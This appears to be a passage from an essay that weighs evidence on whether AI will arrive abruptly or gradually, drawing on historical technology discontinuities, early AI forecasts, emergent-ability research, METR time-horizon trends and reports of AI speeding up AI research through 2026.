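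By Christiano's scoring, the result earned Yudkowsky one bit of credit, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano had. On this result alone, an observer who had trusted both men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of no gold was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano soon withdrew the suggestion that people should actually adjust their trust this way, since neither man had thought very carefully about the Olympiad. Yudkowsky had also considered a gold unlikely, though less so than Christiano.

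The bet was also mainly about when AI would reach a certain level, not how abruptly. Christiano wrote in 2022 that the outcome would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by machine. There was hardly any earlier trend to extrapolate from. Someone who expected smooth but very rapid progress could have given gold a 50% chance, while someone who expected a sudden jump in 2060 could have given it almost none.

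Even so, Christiano had said that a gold might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That large a change implies that a gold is about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff will be hard as if it won't. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put their effort than on gradually making models larger. The 2025 result fits that reasoning poorly, at least in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI's model was a general one.

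The result also depends partly on luck in which problems are set. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems the models solved at the International Mathematical Olympiad were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved before. The same models might have missed gold with a different mix of problems.

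Shortly before the 2025 contest, a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, evidently by Christiano, reviewed the forecast. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of problems in a field he knew well, and had kept his final number low partly to be consistent with his first, even lower guess. Public progress in AI mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had also thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems. He had mainly worried that a more traditional theorem prover might win gold in a year when four complete solutions were enough. He had thought an AI more likely to solve problems 1 and 4, which are often the easiest, along with geometry and certain standard types of equation and inequality. He estimated that solving all of these would win gold in 10% to 20% of years.

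The contests provide some evidence about suddenness, although nobody bet on that question. Within one year, AI went from solving four problems in several days to solving five in a few hours. That is very fast, but weaker systems came first and everyone could see them. Two rival companies also reached the same score in the same month, solving the same five problems. This is closer to what Hanson expected than to one project getting far ahead of the others. However, Yudkowsky's argument depends on AI improving itself without people, which neither system was doing.

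## What past technologies and the growth of AI to 2026 show

Yudkowsky and Christiano each argued from chosen examples, such as nuclear piles, Bitcoin and the first aeroplanes. A few examples can show that technologies sometimes advance abruptly, but not how often. The early forecasts and AI's progress since then provide further evidence, though much of it concerns dates or speed rather than abruptness.

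### How often past technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers kept expanding until 2020, covers 38 trends in 21 areas, from the size of ships to the temperature at which superconductors work. The researchers went about it like this:

1. They looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty.
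2. For each invention they chose something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and collected historical figures for it.
3. They worked out how fast the figures had been improving before each new one.
4. They calculated how many years early the new figure came.

Suppose a figure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has risen in five years by as much as it would have in 100 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts counts this as a discontinuity of 95 years, and counts one of at least 100 years as large. It also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the new figure to be a definite break from it.

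| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 100 years, and a clear break | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 large, clear jumps. Grace (2020) writes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that each event advanced some measure by more than another century on the old trend would have.

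Nuclear weapons, the best-known case, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead in how fast a short message could cross the ocean. In 1987 a new material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity to a level 140 years ahead of the trend.

The numbers are so enormous partly because earlier progress was slow. Messages had crossed the Atlantic by ship for centuries, and ships had gained speed slowly, so almost any electrical method would have been many centuries ahead of the previous trend.

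The result can also depend on which curve the researchers extend. The Great Eastern, a giant British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if earlier growth was exponential, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if growth was already speeding up along a hyperbola, the kind of curve in Solomonoff's equations.

Jumps were much more common in measures of a product's features than in measures of how well it did its job. The 16 trends of the first kind, such as the height of buildings, had 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six of the second kind had only two, neither large. Nuclear weapons released far more energy for their weight, but AI Impacts found no clear sign that they gave more explosive power per dollar. Penicillin did not cause even a ten-year jump in the trend of American deaths from syphilis.

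This gives some support to Christiano's argument that people trying to make something useful will build the weaker versions first, though six trends is a very small sample. Someone can build the tallest tower in the world by spending enough money on that one tower, but a measure of usefulness usually improves only when many things improve together.

Two of the trends concern AI. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Accuracy at labelling pictures also had no such jump in 2012, when AlexNet, the neural network that persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning, won a contest. The chess result is stronger because AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare with AlexNet's.

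Some inventions mattered more because they sped up the progress that followed. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend. The record had been rising by 16 miles per hour each year, and afterwards it rose by 129 each year. The number of books produced in western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, but soon after the invention of printing it began doubling every 43 years. If AI follows this pattern, a new method might cause no great jump itself but still leave people much less time to react to later advances.

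### Why these figures overstate how often jumps happen

AI Impacts looked for jumps where it expected to find them, so its study doesn't measure how common jumps are in general. Suppose 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large, clear jump, and people remember and suggest 12 of those 20, along with 26 others that sounded dramatic but had no such jump. The researchers would then find jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32%, as AI Impacts did, although the rate among all 1,000 would be 2%.

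AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound. It found that about 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps. The chance of a jump at some point is higher, because a technology usually sets many records as it matures. If researchers set 20 records on some measure of AI and each had a 1.4% chance of being such a jump, the chance of at least one would be about 25%. An abrupt arrival would also require the jump to fall between weak machines and very capable ones.

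The study gives good reason to doubt that technologies normally arrive in a jump, but much weaker reason to dismiss a jump in AI, because Good and Yudkowsky both argued that intelligence might be unusual.

### Scoring the early dates

Several early writers gave dates that people can now check.

| Forecast | Expected date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | By 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
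| Turing, 1951: a judge finds it extremely hard to tell a machine from a man | About 2000 | Chatbots managed this in the 2020s |
| Good, 1962: a machine with a baby's ability to learn, and soon a Newton | 1978 | Nothing like it in 1978 |
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not by 2000 | Not yet |
| Solomonoff, 1985: a computer reads almost any English text and uses what it learns | Most likely 1992 to 2020 | Language models did this in the early 2020s |
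| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Not yet, with four years left |

The dates in Solomonoff's row come from adding his estimates for the general theory and for the reading machine. He came closest, but his widest estimates spanned 1991 to 2045. He was also right for the wrong reason, since the general theory never came. He expected a machine that could usefully work on improving itself at about the same time as one that could read, but the reading machines came several years earlier.

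In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser argued that people exaggerate how bad the record of AI forecasts is. Optimism about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and about 1973. After that, few experts discussed them as something to expect soon, and the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about selling expert systems. The famous failed forecasts therefore come largely from one generation of researchers, and don't show that experts have kept promising human-level AI within twenty years.

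Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) were more critical in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They examined five well-known predictions in detail, starting with the plans for the Dartmouth workshop, and concluded that experts had generally been overconfident and poor at predicting when AI would arrive. Their plausible explanation was that people become good at judgements they make often and can soon check, such as tomorrow's weather, but can't get that kind of practice at predicting the arrival of AI.

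Both works are about when AI would arrive, and neither tests whether it would arrive abruptly. Two forecasters in 1962 might have predicted AI by 1978, one expecting it to arrive suddenly that year and the other expecting gradual progress to be complete by then. When 1979 began without AI, both would have been equally wrong about the date, but this would not have shown which of them understood how AI would develop. In the imaginary history B, where one discovery takes machines from a score of 5 to 100 in 2150, the first forecaster would be wrong about the date by 172 years but right that the change would be abrupt.

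A long run of predicted dates passing without AI isn't strong evidence that its arrival had been very unlikely. If AI had a 2% chance of arriving in each year after 1962, there would still be a 27% chance that it hadn't arrived after 64 years.

Testing the claim that AI will arrive suddenly requires checking whether the machines built since it was made improved in small steps.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

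In the early 2020s, researchers thought they had found many individual abilities that appeared abruptly as language models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on sums with three-digit numbers, but scores jumped in a version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

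Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in language models' measured abilities often came from the scoring method, such as one that gives credit for a five-digit answer only if every digit is right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
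| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The model steadily gets more digits right, but if only perfect answers count, its score stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct answers, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

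This explains the jumps, but they still matter, because a person who needs the right sum has no use for four correct digits out of five. However, a researcher who tracked the number of correct digits could have predicted the useful ability, which was impossible according to the original definition.

Later researchers found that changing how tests are scored does not remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tests, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found a way to get some warning of a jump. They gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the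 ability appear earlier, and used the results to predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

By 2026 the dispute was largely over. A single ability can appear quickly, sometimes because of how the test is scored and sometimes for other reasons. Whether AI as a whole advances suddenly is a separate question, because a model has thousands of abilities and they don't all appear at once.

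### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI as a whole is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay professionals to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They run each model six times on every task, fit a curve to its successes, and find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

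The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the machine works. It is also not a sharp limit. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It puts the doubling time at about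 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year.

These estimates of the doubling time show that growth has sped up. The first three come from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025).

| Period | Horizon doubles about every |
|---|---|
| Long-run average before 2025 | 210 days |
| 2024 | 185 days |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days |
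| METR's estimate of November 2026 | 110 days |

Greenblatt had thought that much larger training runs might produce a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. They didn't, and he noted that there had been no very large jumps in progress, even though several models were by then much bigger than GPT-4.

One of the largest steps came early in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast on 14 January that the longest horizon would grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after the previous record-holder. By March Cotra thought her forecast was far too low. But the November figure of 27 hours is close to it, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

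By AI Impacts' method, that step was tiny. At one doubling every 135 days, five hours should have grown to about seven and a half in two and a half months, so a result of 12 hours was about three months early. METR's estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours, and there may have been no jump at all.

The comparison also shows a weakness in measuring jumps by years. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 210 days, a ten-year jump would take a model's horizon from one hour to about 170,000 hours, or 85 years of full-time work. A jump of that size would be obvious without a statistical test. At this pace, even a jump of one or two years would be very large, but AI Impacts would not have counted it.

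Epoch AI found a similar speed-up in its Capabilities Index. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train with rewards to work through a problem in writing before answering. It looks more like the Fairey Delta 2 than the atomic bomb, because the new method mainly made later progress faster.

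METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would lead to an infinity point. That result is less reassuring now because the doubling time has since shortened. Still, a trend that speeds up once or twice and then grows exponentially would produce the same figures as the early part of a hyperbola.

### Whether the horizons measure the right thing

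A curve can look smooth or sudden because of its units. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A tenfold gain in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes could therefore require little real improvement, while a tenfold gain from 30 minutes to five hours required a lot.

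The rate of growth is more reliable than the horizons. METR knows only roughly how long its tasks take humans, because few people attempted each task and some of them failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

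METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with clear instructions and an automatic check of the answer, and the people METR times are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. An employee who knew the project might be much faster, so the same task would count as shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with horizons based on figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

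If the horizons for tests and real work both doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would put real work about 18 months behind the tests. AI's effects would then come later but just as suddenly. Naam argues that the gap is also growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is a short time for judging a trend, but if the gap does keep growing, AI will change the world more gradually than METR's chart suggests.

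Models are weakest where there is no quick way to check an answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI likewise found its clearest evidence of acceleration in programming and mathematics, where companies can reward correct answers automatically. This unevenness makes it less likely that AI will arrive abruptly in all fields at once, unless judgement turns out to be an ability that appears late and quickly.

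### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Steady growth in test scores would not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the feedback that Good described begins only when machines do a lot of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for that feedback and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

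Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR made this estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and conducting about fifteen interviews with employees. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

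Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

It also matters whether Anthropic's models made one jump or began to improve faster. Suppose they used to gain 10 points a year. A single extra jump of 10 points puts them a year ahead of the old trend and keeps them there. If the rate doubles instead, they are a year ahead after one year and three years ahead after three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models alone could fit a single step, which came with a model called Mythos. The models that Anthropic had not released don't fit a single step, because they continue along a steeper line.

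Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

$$L^{0.55}\times C^{0.45}$$

where L is the amount of research labour, whether by people or machines, and C is the computing power available for experiments. To double progress through labour alone, a company would need about three and a half times as much of it. If it doubled labour and computing power together, progress would also double, and labour would account for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would want to buy them more computers, and that once this is included, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

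The objection matters for takeoff because computers cost money and take time to build, whereas a faster program can be copied at once. But it may understate AI's role in the growth, since the company may have bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that further improvements won't get much harder to find, and researchers who study the returns to research disagree about that. In the first week of November, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it might soon meet its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and Cotra read METR's report as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic counted the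 threshold as met, based on what it expected from future models.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, had reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the laboratory credited this to more computing power and more investment by the organisation.

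Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded less cautious a few weeks later. He said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

The two statements from Google could both be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without AI, and AI might be doing just enough to keep it steady. The situation may also have changed between the report and the interview. Google's report doesn't contradict METR's either, since companies may be at different stages. When METR included models from all developers, it found a speed-up of only 1.4 times.

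If Anthropic alone were moving at twice the old speed, each year it would gain on its rivals by a year of progress at the old speed, and Yudkowsky's picture of one project pulling away would start to look more realistic. But METR said the gap might instead exist because Anthropic's earlier models were scored too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

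### How much practice people have had

If Solomonoff meant in 1967 that people would have no useful experience with weaker machines first, he was wrong about the machines built so far. People wrote draughts programs in the 1950s and later built models that could do half a minute of a programmer's work, then an hour, then more than a day. Millions of people used these models, and researchers studied how they failed.

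However, each stage now goes by more quickly. Here is how long the best horizon would spend in three stages of equal importance to an employer, if it grew at the long-run rate or at the rate of late 2026:

| Horizon | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One minute to one hour | 41 months | 21 months |
| One hour to a 40-hour week | 37 months | 19 months |
| A 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour year | 39 months | 20 months |

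Twenty months is enough time to find many faults and fix some, but it is much less than the ten years that safeguards took in the earlier examples. A new model may also have faults that the last one was too weak to have.

Measuring the machines may also take longer than building better ones. METR considered measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its older tasks, so it needed new ones. Timing a person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year, and at the current rate the best horizon would grow tenfold in that time. People could then be using many capable machines without knowing how capable they were.

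So the record up to December 2026 is a poor fit for an abrupt arrival, though it fits a fast takeoff somewhat better. That judgement applies only to language models and similar systems. If Byrnes is right that a different and much better method has yet to be discovered, experience with today's models may not help much with systems that use that method.

### When steady progress feels sudden

People in one field may experience something close to what Solomonoff expected, even while the overall trend stays smooth. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), MIT researchers Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff surveyed 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months.

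The survey measures what young mathematicians expect rather than what machines can do, and those most worried about AI may have been the most likely to answer. But the change was recent and widespread. Almost all respondents replied before OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical results on 6 October 2026, so they were not reacting to those results.

An example shows how this can happen without any jump in AI. Suppose the problems that earn a young researcher a job take between 100 and 400 hours, and a model can solve a problem once its horizon is longer than the time the problem takes. The horizon starts at one minute and doubles every 3.6 months.

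- For 45 months the model solves none of these problems.
- During the next seven months it goes from solving none to solving all of them.
- Nothing unusual happens to the model in month 45. It improves at the same rate before and after.

Real models don't go from failure to success so abruptly. If the chance of solving a given problem rose from 20% to 80% while the horizon grew 25-fold, the rise would take about 17 months. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, so mathematics has its own horizons.

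In the example, how much warning people get depends on what they track. A mathematician who tests each new model on research problems sees the models fail for almost four years, and then has seven months to change plans. A mathematician who instead follows the horizon, and knows roughly how long the problems take, could work out the date years in advance.
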